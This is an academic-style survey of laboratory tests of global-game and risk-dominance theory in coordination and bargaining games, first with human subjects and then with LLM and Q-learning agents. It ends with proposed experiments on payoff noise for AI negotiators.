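Experimenters can test a global game in the laboratory by giving subjects noisy signals and paying them according to the outcome. The theory predicts that each subject will switch actions at a particular signal, and that this cut-off will move in a particular way when the payoffs or the errors in the signals change. Most of these experiments use coordination games, in which everyone prefers the same equilibrium but takes a risk by playing for it. The results can therefore be compared with two cut-offs, the risk-dominant one and the jointly best one, at which subjects take the risky action whenever they would all gain from taking it together.

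### Cut-offs in groups of fifteen

Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004), in *The Theory of Global Games on Test*, compared subjects who all knew the payoffs with subjects who each saw a private signal. Their discussion paper, *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (2001), gives detailed results for 25 sessions of 15 students each, in Frankfurt and Barcelona.

Students in groups of 15 each chose between a safe payoff and a risky action that paid Y if enough of them chose it and nothing otherwise. Y was equally likely to be anywhere from 10 to 90. The risky action succeeded if at least 15(80 − Y)/Z students chose it, where Z was 60 or 100, so a higher Y made success both easier and more valuable. In 13 sessions the students knew Y. In the other 12, each saw Y plus an error of up to 10 in either direction. Students in all sessions made ten choices in each of 16 rounds, and halfway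 through, the safe payoff switched from 20 to 50 or from 50 to 20.

As the errors vanish, a player at the cut-off thinks that the number of others choosing the risky action is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 14. Suppose Z is 60 and the safe payoff is 20. At Y = 44, the risky action succeeds if at least eight others choose it, which has a probability of 7/15, so it is worth about 20.5. Just below 44, it needs nine others and is worth only about 17.6. The cut-off is therefore 44. The observed figures in the table are the average values of Y at which the risky action began to succeed among students who had not played the game before.

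| Safe payoff | Z | Jointly best cut-off | Global-game limit | Observed, Y known | Predicted, private signals | Observed, private signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 20 | 33.3 | 26.6 | 32.4 | 29.4 |
| 20 | 60 | 20 | 44.0 | 40.5 | 41.8 | 44.2 |
| 50 | 100 | 50 | 60.0 | 51.6 | 61.0 | 52.8 |
| 50 | 60 | 50 | 64.0 | 52.8 | 66.0 | 54.7 |

About 92 percent of the students' strategies were consistent with a sensible cut-off. When Y was known, the average cut-off always lay between the jointly best one and the global-game limit, and it was very close to the jointly best one when the safe payoff was 50. Changes in the payoffs moved it in the predicted direction, though with Z at 60 the higher safe payoff raised it by only 12 points instead of 20. (The rows with Z at 100 rest on just two sessions for each kind of information.)

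Cut-offs varied about as much between groups that knew Y as between groups with private signals. The groups that knew Y did not settle on very different cut-offs, even though the game has many equilibria when payoffs are known.

Private signals raised the cut-off by about 2.5 points on average. Heinemann and colleagues treat known payoffs as the case of very small errors and conclude that the theory predicts the opposite of the actual effect of information. Their predictions support this conclusion only when the safe payoff is 20. When it is 50, the predicted cut-off with private signals is 1 to 2 points above the limit for very small errors, and the observed difference is about the same size.

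The use of cut-offs is weak evidence for iterated deletion, because a student who expects the others to choose at random should also take the risky action only when Y is high enough. When payoffs were known, the students' choices fit a simple rule fairly well: each student acts as if every other student will take the risk with a probability of two thirds. Heinemann and colleagues took that number from the data, so it needs to be tested on new data. In later experiments with games played only once, Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2009) again found that average behaviour was fairly predictable but that no Nash equilibrium, pure or mixed, described it.

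Past experience also affected the cut-offs. When the safe payoff was 20, groups that had started with a safe payoff of 50 had a cut-off about 5 points lower than groups that had started with 20. The global-game prediction depends only on the current game, so it can't account for this difference.

### Two players who learn from their losses

*Equilibrium selection through incomplete information in coordination games* (Cabrales, Nagel and Armenter, 2007) uses a game that requires much easier reasoning. Two players each choose between a safe action that pays X and a risky action that pays 80 if both choose it and nothing otherwise. X is 50, 60, 70, 80 or 90, and each player sees one of five signals, which narrows X down to two or three values. Deletion starts from the signals that indicate a high X and eliminates the risky action at every signal in only four rounds. The players should therefore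 always choose the safe action, with no cut-off inside the range of signals.

The experiment had 11 sessions of 16 students, split into two separate groups of eight, whose members played 50 rounds with random partners. When the students received private signals, they took about 30 rounds to reach the predicted behaviour. By the end, they chose the risky action only 12 percent of the time even at the signal that favoured it most. When they knew X instead, they still often chose the risky action at X = 50, averaging 62 percent over all rounds.

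The students' written comments gave no sign that they had worked through the deletion. They seemed to give up the risky action after it had earned them nothing. To test this explanation, Cabrales and colleagues changed the payoffs to make mistakes less damaging without changing the theory's prediction. In both versions, at the state most favourable to the risky action, a player who knows the payoffs should take it only if the other player takes it with probability at least 5/8. In the original version, the loss from a wrong choice is 50 if the partner plays safe and 30 if the partner takes the risk. In the new version, these losses are 20 and 12.

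If the students had been reasoning by deletion, this change shouldn't have mattered. But only four of the eight groups with private signals settled on the safe action at the signal most favourable to the risky action. Two settled on the risky action, and in the other two the students chose it 60 and 66 percent of the time. Small incentives may also be a serious problem for noisy demands, because players in Van Essen's model gain very little by moving towards 50 when the errors are small.

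### Does greater precision move the cut-off?

The most direct test of the argument from vanishing noise is to make signals more accurate. Szkup and Trevino (2020), in *Sentiments, strategic uncertainty, and information structures in coordination games*, varied the accuracy of signals between groups. The subjects were students at New York University, and each played 50 rounds with the same partner. The safe action paid nothing. The risky action cost 18 and returned the state t if both players chose it and t was positive. If t was at least 100, the risky action returned t even if only one player chose it.

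When t is known, the jointly best cut-off is 18. The risk-dominant one is 36, because half of 36 just covers the cost of 18. The students knew that t came from a normal distribution with a mean and standard deviation of 50. Students with inaccurate signals should rely more on this distribution. Because its mean is well above the cost, each should expect the other to take the risk, and so should take it even at a low signal. More accurate signals should therefore raise the cut-off towards 36.

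| Standard deviation of the errors | Students | Predicted cut-off | Estimated cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 44 | 18.7 | 35.8 |
| 10 | 40 | 28.3 | 40.2 |
| 1 | 38 | 35.3 | 27.6 |
| 0 (t known) | 22 | Several equilibria | 22.1 |

About 93 percent of the students used cut-offs, but greater accuracy moved the cut-offs in the direction opposite to the prediction. The cut-off was significantly lower with a standard deviation of 1 than with 10 or 20, while the difference between 10 and 20 was not statistically significant. When the students knew t exactly, more than three quarters of them switched at 18, the jointly best value.

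People seem to become more willing to take the risk as their information improves. The theory could still be right if errors with a standard deviation of 1 are too large to test it, and experiments can't rule this out because no laboratory can reach the limit of vanishing noise. But this explanation is less simple, since it requires the cut-off to rise from about 28 back to 36 as the errors shrink further, then drop to about 22 when they disappear.

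To find out why, Szkup and Trevino asked another 58 students what they believed about the state and about their partner's action. Their estimates of the state were accurate on average, especially when signals were precise, but they were too optimistic about their partner's willingness to take the risk when signals were precise and too pessimistic when signals were imprecise. The cut-offs suggest the same thing. With a standard deviation of 1, a student who switches at 27.6 acts as if the partner has about a 0.65 probability of taking the risk, whereas the equilibrium probability at the cut-off is about 0.5.

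Students with the most precise private signals gained from this optimism, earning an average of 34.5 per round instead of the 23.6 they would have earned in the predicted equilibrium. Getting to know their partners probably doesn't fully explain the optimism, since cut-offs were similar in a version with new partners every round. In *Information acquisition and self-selection in coordination games*, Szkup and Trevino find the same pattern when subjects choose the precision of their own signals. Those who choose more precise signals set lower cut-offs than the theory predicts, and those who choose less precise ones set higher cut-offs.

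### From the ultimatum game to the demand game

In the coordination games, subjects usually departed from the theory in the direction that was best for everyone. When bargainers face two exact divisions of a pie, no direction is best for both, because one player's gain is the other's loss. Fischer, Güth and colleagues (2006), in *From ultimatum to Nash bargaining*, tested risk dominance in a game of this kind, without noise in the payoffs.

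Player 1 demands part of a pie of 100. With probability w, player 2 sees the demand and can accept or reject it, as in the ultimatum game. Otherwise, she makes her own demand without seeing his, and the rules of the demand game apply. Both players know w. If player 2 accepts anything she sees, player 1 can get 100w on average by demanding the whole pie. The equilibria are therefore the exact divisions that give him at least 100w.

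A higher w makes a large demand safer for player 1, since player 2 is more likely to see it and give in. Suppose the players compare the split x : 100 − x with one that is slightly less favourable to player 1. At the slightly lower split, player 1 would lose about (1 − w)x by returning alone to the higher demand, because he would still get it whenever player 2 saw it. Comparing the products of the deviation losses then shows that neither split risk-dominates the other when

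$$100-x=(1-w)x,\qquad x=\frac{100}{2-w}.$$

The risk-dominant demand for player 1 therefore rises from 50 when w is 0 to 100 when w is 1.

Sixty students in Berlin played this game for 60 rounds with changing partners and four values of w.

| Chance that player 2 sees the demand | Risk-dominant demand, player 1 | Average demand, player 1 | Average demand, uninformed player 2 | Breakdowns when player 2 is uninformed | Rejections when player 2 is informed |
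|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.6 | 50.3 | 49.5 | 6.8% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 58.8 | 50.5 | 49.0 | 5.4% | 0.9% |
| 0.7 | 76.9 | 55.7 | 47.8 | 38.1% | 11.3% |
| 0.9 | 90.9 | 58.6 | 44.9 | 42.9% | 22.1% |

The demands moved in the predicted direction, but by far less than predicted. Fifty was the most common demand in both roles at every value of w, and it became more common with experience. In the last 20 rounds, 13 of the 30 students in the role of player 1 had the same median demand for all four values of w.

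The prediction fails partly because it assumes that an informed player 2 will accept any offer. Under that assumption, player 1 demands at least 70 in every equilibrium when w is 0.7, and at least 90 when w is 0.9, so the lower demands observed in those cases are not evidence against risk dominance in particular. The offers that students rejected averaged about a third of the pie, and these rejections made large demands unprofitable. When w was 0.9, about 24 percent of negotiations failed and the average demand was 58.6, so player 1 earned at most about 44 on average. An equal offer would probably have earned close to 50, since when w was low, most demands were for exactly half and the students almost never rejected a demand.

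When w was low, Fischer and colleagues found agreement in about 94 percent of the simultaneous negotiations, at demands close to 50:50. This result is consistent with risk dominance and with the Nash solution that Nash's smoothing selects, but also with a habit of sharing equally. Such a habit also explains why the demands hardly changed when w rose.

These students also faced the sharp line between compatible and incompatible demands, so the experiment doesn't test smoothing. In 1993 Ken Binmore, Swierzbinski, Hsu and Proulx had subjects play a smoothed demand game after conditioning them on different splits. Without this conditioning, an experimenter could mistake a 50:50 habit from outside the laboratory for an effect of the smoothing. In 2011 Feltovich and Swierzbinski studied strategic uncertainty in the demand game by adding cheap talk and contracts.

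### When two kinds of equality conflict

Around 1980, Alvin Roth and his collaborators ran a series of experiments that could distinguish the Nash solution from equal division of the money, which Crawford describes in his lectures. Two subjects bargained over 100 lottery tickets by exchanging messages and proposals on a computer. Each ticket gave its holder a 1 percent chance of winning a prize, typically $5 for one subject and $20 for the other. If they did not agree by a deadline, neither won anything.

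A subject who cares only about winning his own prize wants as many tickets as possible, whatever his attitude to risk. The number of tickets can therefore serve as his payoff, and the Nash solution is 50:50 regardless of the prizes. The two subjects would have the same expected winnings if the one with the $5 prize got 80 tickets and the one with the $20 prize got 20, because 80 percent of $5 and 20 percent of $20 are both $4.

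When the subjects knew only their own prizes, almost all of them agreed on 50:50. When both knew both prizes, the agreements varied much more and averaged about halfway between 50:50 and 80:20. The payoffs in tickets were the same in both cases, with a Nash product of 2500 for 50:50 and 1600 for 80:20, so risk dominance favours 50:50 in both. The average agreement between subjects who knew both prizes was far from that prediction.

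Part of the explanation may be that the subjects cared about fairness, so that tickets did not measure their true payoffs. But they also used fairness strategically. In one treatment, only the subject with the $20 prize knew both prizes, and this subject usually refused to reveal the $20. Many of those with the $5 prize suspected unfair treatment, yet most settled for 50:50. Crawford argues that they did so to avoid a breakdown, because 50:50 was the only standard of equality that both sides had enough information to apply.

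Between 8 and 33 percent of the negotiations failed, most often when both subjects knew enough to apply more than one standard or when they were unsure what the other knew. Roth proposed that the bargainers were in effect playing a two-demand game. If the two standards are 50:50 and 80:20, then in the mixed equilibrium the $5 player asks for 80 with probability 3/5 and the $20 player asks for 50 with probability 3/8, so talks fail 22.5 percent of the time. This rate is within the observed range, although Crawford notes that a later, more comprehensive experiment raised problems for the explanation.

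### A test with noisy signals and conflicting demands

None of these experiments gives the players of a demand game noisy signals of their payoffs. To predict what such players would do, an analyst has to extrapolate from coordination games, many of which give both players the same payoffs, unlike most bargaining.

Heinemann (2024), in *An experimental test of the global-game selection in coordination games*, studied games with asymmetric players. A simple rule is for each player to consider the other's two actions equally likely and choose the best reply. The result matches the global-game prediction in symmetric games but can differ from it in asymmetric ones. Where the two differed, the simple rule predicted individual choices better.

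In the game with splits of 60:40 and 30:70, this difference would waste part of the pie. A player 1 who follows the simple rule switches at t = 0, where half of 60 equals the safe 30. Player 2 switches at t = −5, where half of 70, plus 5, equals the safe 40. For t between −5 and 0, both would make their lower demand and leave 30 of the pie unclaimed. The global-game argument instead predicts that they switch together at about −2.3 and leave nothing unclaimed.

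A good experiment would also have to distinguish risk dominance from a preference for equal division. The original game can't do this, because 60:40 is both risk-dominant and closer to equal. Giving player 2 an outside offer of 20 would make 30:70 risk-dominant, while 60:40 would still be the more equal division of the money. If subjects kept choosing 60:40, the small-noise argument would not explain their choices.

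## Applying the method to AI negotiators

Companies have begun to let software negotiate for them. Walmart started using an automated platform from Pactum in 2022 to renegotiate supplier contracts, as Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) report in *Advancing AI Negotiations*. Small-noise arguments might suit software negotiators better than human ones, because software can solve for a cut-off exactly and whoever runs the negotiation can choose the noise. But the arguments also require both sides to describe the noise in the same way, receive separate but closely related signals, and have little public information.

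No published experiment appears to have given AI agents noisy private signals of the payoffs in a one-shot game where each side prefers a different agreement. The closest evidence comes from a game between investors.

### AI investors with private signals

In *Ex Machina*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues simulate a mutual fund with 50 investors, 30 of whom choose at the same time whether to redeem their shares. Redeeming pays 1. Staying pays 2θ minus a loss that grows with the number of investors who redeem, where θ is the strength of the fund's investments. When θ is between 0.5 and 0.77, all 30 redeeming and all 30 staying are both equilibria.

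Each investor was a separate call to DeepSeek R1-0528, a large language model (LLM) from May 2025 that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The researchers set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, to zero. Even so, investors given identical prompts often chose differently when the prompt stated θ exactly and both equilibria were possible. At θ = 0.55, some investors assumed in their reasoning that everyone would stay because that was best for all, while others treated both actions as equally likely or looked for the safest choice.

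The choices became much more orderly when each investor instead received a private signal of θ with an error of up to 0.01 or 0.05. Investors then switched their redemption decisions close to the global-game cut-off, which is about 0.572 with these payoffs. At θ = 0.55 with errors of up to 0.05, the investor in every reasoning text expected the others to follow a cut-off rule.

This is good evidence that private noise can coordinate LLM agents in a single play. But some of the reasoning texts explicitly described the problem as a global game, so the model may have reproduced the textbook solution from its training data. Anand and colleagues got similar results from a prompt without the mutual-fund setting, but any such prompt still has to describe the signals, and that description may be what triggers the textbook solution. Documents in real negotiations rarely describe the uncertainty so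 neatly.

The experiment also does little to distinguish the theory from a much simpler rule, in which an investor thinks each of the others is equally likely to redeem or stay, and so switches at about 0.558. At θ = 0.55 with errors of up to 0.05, the global-game cut-off implies 21 or 22 redemptions on average, and the simple rule implies about 17. In the one round the paper describes in detail, 16 investors redeemed. A single round can't decide between the two because its result depends too much on which signals the investors happened to receive.

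Anand and colleagues also tested Q-learning, an older method in which a program estimates the value of each action from the rewards it has received. When the programs knew θ, they settled on the simple rule's cut-off of 0.558. With signal errors of up to 0.05, they redeemed more often than the theory predicts. If the fund could default, they redeemed even where staying was dominant, because a few payoffs of zero lowered their estimate of staying's value and they then rarely tried it again. A bargaining program trained this way might stop making high demands after a few failed deals and leave part of the pie unclaimed.

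Yang (2024), in *AI Coordination and Self-fulfilling Financial Crises*, trained Q-learning programs to decide whether to attack a currency, running 1,000 training sessions for each setting. The programs' cut-offs rose as private signals became more accurate, which matches the theory but not the behavior of human subjects. However, the programs attacked too rarely when signals were inaccurate, and sometimes too often when they were accurate. Public signals made the cut-off vary more between sessions, and the programs sometimes coordinated on a signal unrelated to the payoffs. An analyst forecasting how such programs will bargain would do better to simulate their training than to solve for the equilibrium.

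LLM agents may not need to reason through many rounds of deletion. *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* (2025) finds that they reason at most about one step ahead in a guessing game, less than human subjects do, although their guesses approach the equilibrium with repetition. The investors in *Ex Machina* avoided the long chain of reasoning by working out directly where an investor would be indifferent. LLM agents can do the same only if they know the payoffs and the distribution of the errors.

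### Demand games and tournaments

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 LLMs play 38 games, including a Nash demand game. When models played one another, their average demands were between 32 and 51 percent of the pie. Anthropic's models asked for 32 to 41 percent, and two players who each ask for 41 percent leave 18 percent of the pie unclaimed.

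This resembles the caution of players in the noisy-demand models, but Affonso's game had no noise. Doubts about the other's demand are not a good explanation for such low demands either. If both players' doubts are normal and equally large, the equilibrium demand never falls below about 43.6, whatever their size. The same two players also met repeatedly and saw the full history, so they could settle on a split through experience. (Affonso's totals need checking too, since the preprint reports 54,560 trials for one of its two designs but only 51,906 overall.)

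The two large tournaments measured bargaining skill, but neither varied the noise to see whether the agreements changed. Vaccaro and colleagues asked 253 people to write instructions for negotiating agents, then ran about 120,000 negotiations over a chair, a lease and a job offer. All the agents used GPT-4o-mini at a temperature of 0.20. Agents with warmer instructions reached more deals but claimed less in each, while more dominant agents claimed more. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) put nine LLMs into a market of carriers and shippers alongside hand-written and trained programs, for 40 simulated days per model and role. It measured how often they made a deal and how much they earned.

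*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) comes closer to a test of selection. Two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B repeatedly play games that include the battle of the sexes, in which both players want to match but prefer different matches. In one experiment, the agents must learn the payoffs from noisy private observations. But the study tests whether play converges to an equilibrium. Repeated play also lets the agents learn each other's habits, so any agreement could come from that experience and not from the noise.

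### Copies of one model

A buyer and a seller may both use the same model. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 13 models play one-shot games without communication, telling each agent that its counterpart was running the same model. They scored the best joint outcome as 1, the worst symmetric equilibrium as 0, and the worst outcome as −1.

Most models did well when both copies of a model gained from choosing the same action. When the copies needed to choose different actions, several smaller models scored below −0.5. In the battle of the sexes, Gemma 4 e4B scored −0.88, while GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the two strongest models tested, scored between 0.47 and 0.60. Bargaining may cause similar problems, because one side must ask for more and the other for less. In the 60:40 game, if both copies decide to be tough, one asks for 60, the other asks for 70, and both get nothing.

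All the agents knew the payoffs, so this is evidence about identical reasoning without noisy signals. Copies might also coordinate on a focal point, an option that stands out for reasons other than its payoff. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses focal points as an explanation of human success in such games. If both copies favour round numbers or equal shares, that habit could determine the split before small noise matters.

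Copies may also make the same errors. Suppose each agent's reading of the state t contains a shared error of up to 1 and a separate error of up to 0.1. The shared error cancels when an agent compares its reading with the other's, so the agents still switch at about −2.3. If the copies read the same documents in exactly the same way, they have no separate errors, so each knows the other's reading. Both splits are then equilibria again whenever that reading is between −30 and 30.

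The effect of errors in the demands depends on the direction of their correlation. Suppose each agent's demand has a normal error with a standard deviation of 5, and each receives its planned demand if the talks succeed. With independent errors, both ask for about 45.0, and about 8 percent of deals fail. If both agents always overstate or understate their demands together by the same amount, the errors add up, so both still ask for equal shares, but of 44.1, and about 12 percent of deals fail. If both agents instead misjudge the price by the same amount in the same direction, the errors cancel and every division is an equilibrium again.

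### Different developers

Agents from different developers are more likely to have separate errors, but they may disagree about what those errors look like. Suppose the errors in the 60:40 game are normal with a standard deviation of 1, and each agent thinks the other's readings of t are too low by 0.7 on average. If each knows the other thinks this, the cut-off moves from −2.3 to about 10, so at t = 0 they agree on 30:70. Each player thinks the other has probably seen a lower value, so player 1 expects player 2 to ask for 70, and player 2 expects player 1 to settle for 30.

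Making the errors smaller does not help if the suspicion shrinks in proportion. The cut-off stays near 10, even though both agents become almost certain of the payoffs. An analyst would therefore need to know what each developer's system assumes about the other's, and neither developer is likely to publish that.

The agents may also disagree about what a good agreement is. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) considers companies that train their systems separately and use different rules for choosing between agreements. In its example, two players get (4, 1) if both choose B, (2, 2) if both choose S, and nothing otherwise. B gives the larger total, while S gives more to the worse-off player. Tossing a fair coin between them gives the largest Nash product, with average payoffs of 3 and 1.5.

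Private payoff noise would not settle this disagreement even between perfectly rational agents. An agent who deviates alone from either equilibrium loses its entire payoff, so the product of the two agents' losses is 4 × 1 = 4 at one equilibrium and 2 × 2 = 4 at the other. Because the products are equal, neither equilibrium is risk-dominant, and Carlsson and van Damme's theorem does not predict which one the agents will play.

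Even when one split is risk-dominant, agents may not follow it if they were built to use a different rule. In the 60:40 game with an outside offer of 20 for player 2, maximising the Nash product gives 30:70, while equalising money gives 60:40. If player 1's agent equalises money and player 2's maximises the Nash product, they ask for 60 and 70 and the talks fail. If the rules are swapped, they ask for 30 and 40 and waste the remaining 30.

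Stastny and colleagues found failures of this kind in repeated games between separately trained learning programs. Performance fell slightly when the programs pursued the same rule, and sharply when they pursued different ones. The researchers then let a program keep a set of acceptable rules and pick again when it detected that the other was following a different one. Coordination failed only if the two sets had no rule in common. But a program that accepts two rules will end up following the one preferred by an opponent that accepts only one of them. Each company therefore has a reason to make its agent less flexible, and if both do, the talks can fail.

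### Agents that can talk or inspect each other

Software agents can easily exchange messages and data, which makes it hard to keep their information private. If the two agents in the 60:40 game can prove to each other what they have read, they will share the same best estimate of t, and both splits will be equilibria for most estimates near zero. To preserve the selection, a platform would have to block such exchanges or, as the result of Mahdavifar and colleagues suggests, make them noisy enough.

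Talk can also determine which agreement agents reach, even without noise. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), public messages changed what the agents wrote in their private reasoning. They wrote about reassuring the others and keeping to an established pattern instead of working out the best move for the current round. A forecast for agents that can talk should therefore start with what they are likely to say rather than how precise their signals are.

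News may also spread gradually from agent to agent. In *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026), a simulation with LLM depositors in a social network, 81 percent of uninsured depositors withdrew their money, compared with 35 percent of insured ones. The overall pattern lay between the all-or-nothing equilibria of the model with known payoffs and the nearly complete run in the global game. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026), which studies LLM agents given corrupted public information, notes more generally that global-game theory doesn't establish how such agents form beliefs.

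If one agent can read the other's instructions, it may know the other's demand before choosing its own. If those instructions are fixed and set the demand at 60, its best reply is to demand 40. The side that can make such a commitment first gets the larger share, whatever the noise in the payoffs.

### Adding noise on purpose

A platform could remove much of the uncertainty about the noise by adding the noise itself. It could act as the intermediary in Van Essen's model and add a random error, drawn from a published distribution, to each bid and ask. Both agents would then know the distribution, and the platform could make the two errors independent. It would have to keep the errors secret until the agents had submitted their prices, since an agent that could predict its own error would adjust its price to cancel it.

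Suppose the object is worth 100 to the buyer and nothing to the seller, the errors are uniform, and the price is halfway between the altered bid and ask. Each side's average payoff is its share at the average price multiplied by the probability of trade. Solving for the best replies gives the following equilibrium:

| Largest error | Seller's ask | Buyer's bid | Deals that fail | Average payoff of each side |
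|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 37.4 | 62.6 | 6.9% | 46.5 |
| 10 | 42.0 | 58.0 | 1.9% | 49.0 |
| 5 | 45.5 | 54.5 | 0.5% | 49.8 |
| 1 | 49.0 | 51.0 | 0.02% | 50.0 |

With errors of up to 5, the platform would destroy about 5,000 good deals in every million. That loss is worth accepting if the agents would otherwise fail to agree much more often, but unnecessary if they would have settled on 50 anyway.

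Smaller errors cause fewer deals to fail but, as before, leave the agents little to gain by moving towards the middle. With errors of up to 5, an ask of 65.5 and a bid of 74.5, the buyer's best reply raises its average payoff by only 0.06. An agent that computes its payoff exactly will still make this change, but one that learns only from realised payoffs would need roughly 25,000 negotiations with the old bid and as many with the new one to detect the difference reliably.

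The agents must also lose something when a deal fails. If they could resubmit their prices at once, they would lose almost nothing, and neither would have much reason to moderate its demand. A human negotiator may not want to start again, but software can retry in milliseconds. The platform would have to ban retries or charge for them, and stop the two companies from completing the failed deal elsewhere.

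The agents could also still prevent trade by choosing extreme prices. As in Van Essen's model, a platform can rule this out by rejecting bids below the seller's cost, but only if it knows that cost. Needing this information weakens one of the scheme's main advantages, that the agents can find the middle price without the platform knowing what the object is worth to either side.

The hardest question is who chooses the price rule. With the midpoint price, both sides prefer small errors, so they needn't dispute the size of the noise. But the split of the surplus depends on how much weight the rule gives the bid. On a deal with a surplus of $1 million and very small errors, lowering that weight from 50 to 45 percent transfers about $50,000 to the seller. Companies that understand this will bargain over the weight before they join a platform, and noise in the later demands won't settle that negotiation.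 A platform can avoid the dispute only if it is neutral or if both sides have nowhere else to trade.

### A direct test

A test of payoff noise could use the earlier table for the splits 60:40 and 30:70, with the state t equally likely to take any value from −100 to 100. The experimenter would add an outside offer of 20, paid when the demands are incompatible, for player 1 in one treatment and player 2 in another. The theory predicts that both players switch at almost the same signal, and that this signal depends on who has the offer. The table compares the theory's predictions with those of two simpler rules. Under the first, an agent treats the other's two demands as equally likely. Under the second, the agents choose 60:40, the more equal division of money, whenever it is an equilibrium.

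| Outside offer | Global-game cut-off | Equal odds, player 1 | Equal odds, player 2 | 60:40 whenever possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 has 20 | −8.2 | −10 | −5 | −30 |
| Neither | −2.3 | 0 | −5 | −30 |
| Player 2 has 20 | 2.7 | 0 | 5 | −20 |

Each game is one-shot, so the experimenter can collect the two players' decisions separately and pair them afterwards. Six models from different developers would be enough to start with. Each would play both roles under two sets of instructions, one saying that the other agent is a copy and one saying that it comes from another developer. The maximum signal error would be 1, 5 or 20 in three conditions, and in a fourth both agents would know t. With ten independent calls at every whole-number signal from −40 to 40, the design would need about 233,000 calls.

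The clearest evidence against the theory would be a cut-off that hardly moved between the first and last rows when the errors were at most 1. The theory predicts a shift of about 11 points, so a shift of less than half that would be a serious failure. A gap of about 5 points between where the two roles switch, as there is under equal odds, would also count against the theory. If the agents behaved the same way when they knew t exactly, the noise would not be responsible for the selection.

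Changing the precision should have little effect. With no outside offer and errors of up to 20, the predicted cut-offs are still about −1.8 for player 1 and −2.9 for player 2. *Costly information acquisition in a speculative attack* (Szkup and Trevino, 2015) also reports that human subjects drift towards the jointly best outcome. That drift can't occur here, because neither split is best for both players. Any change would have to come from something else, such as a growing preference for equal shares.

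To check whether agents are recalling a textbook result, the experimenter could describe half the games as ordinary business disputes, and in some games restrict t to between −20 and 20, where the deletion argument doesn't apply. If agents still switched near −2.3, they would be using the familiar formula without checking that its conditions held.

A second experiment could test the platform's noisy demands by changing only the price rule. With errors of up to 10, the average price should be about 71 when the bid has a weight of 25 percent and about 29 when it has a weight of 75 percent. An agent that always aims for an equal split would keep the average price near 50 under both rules.
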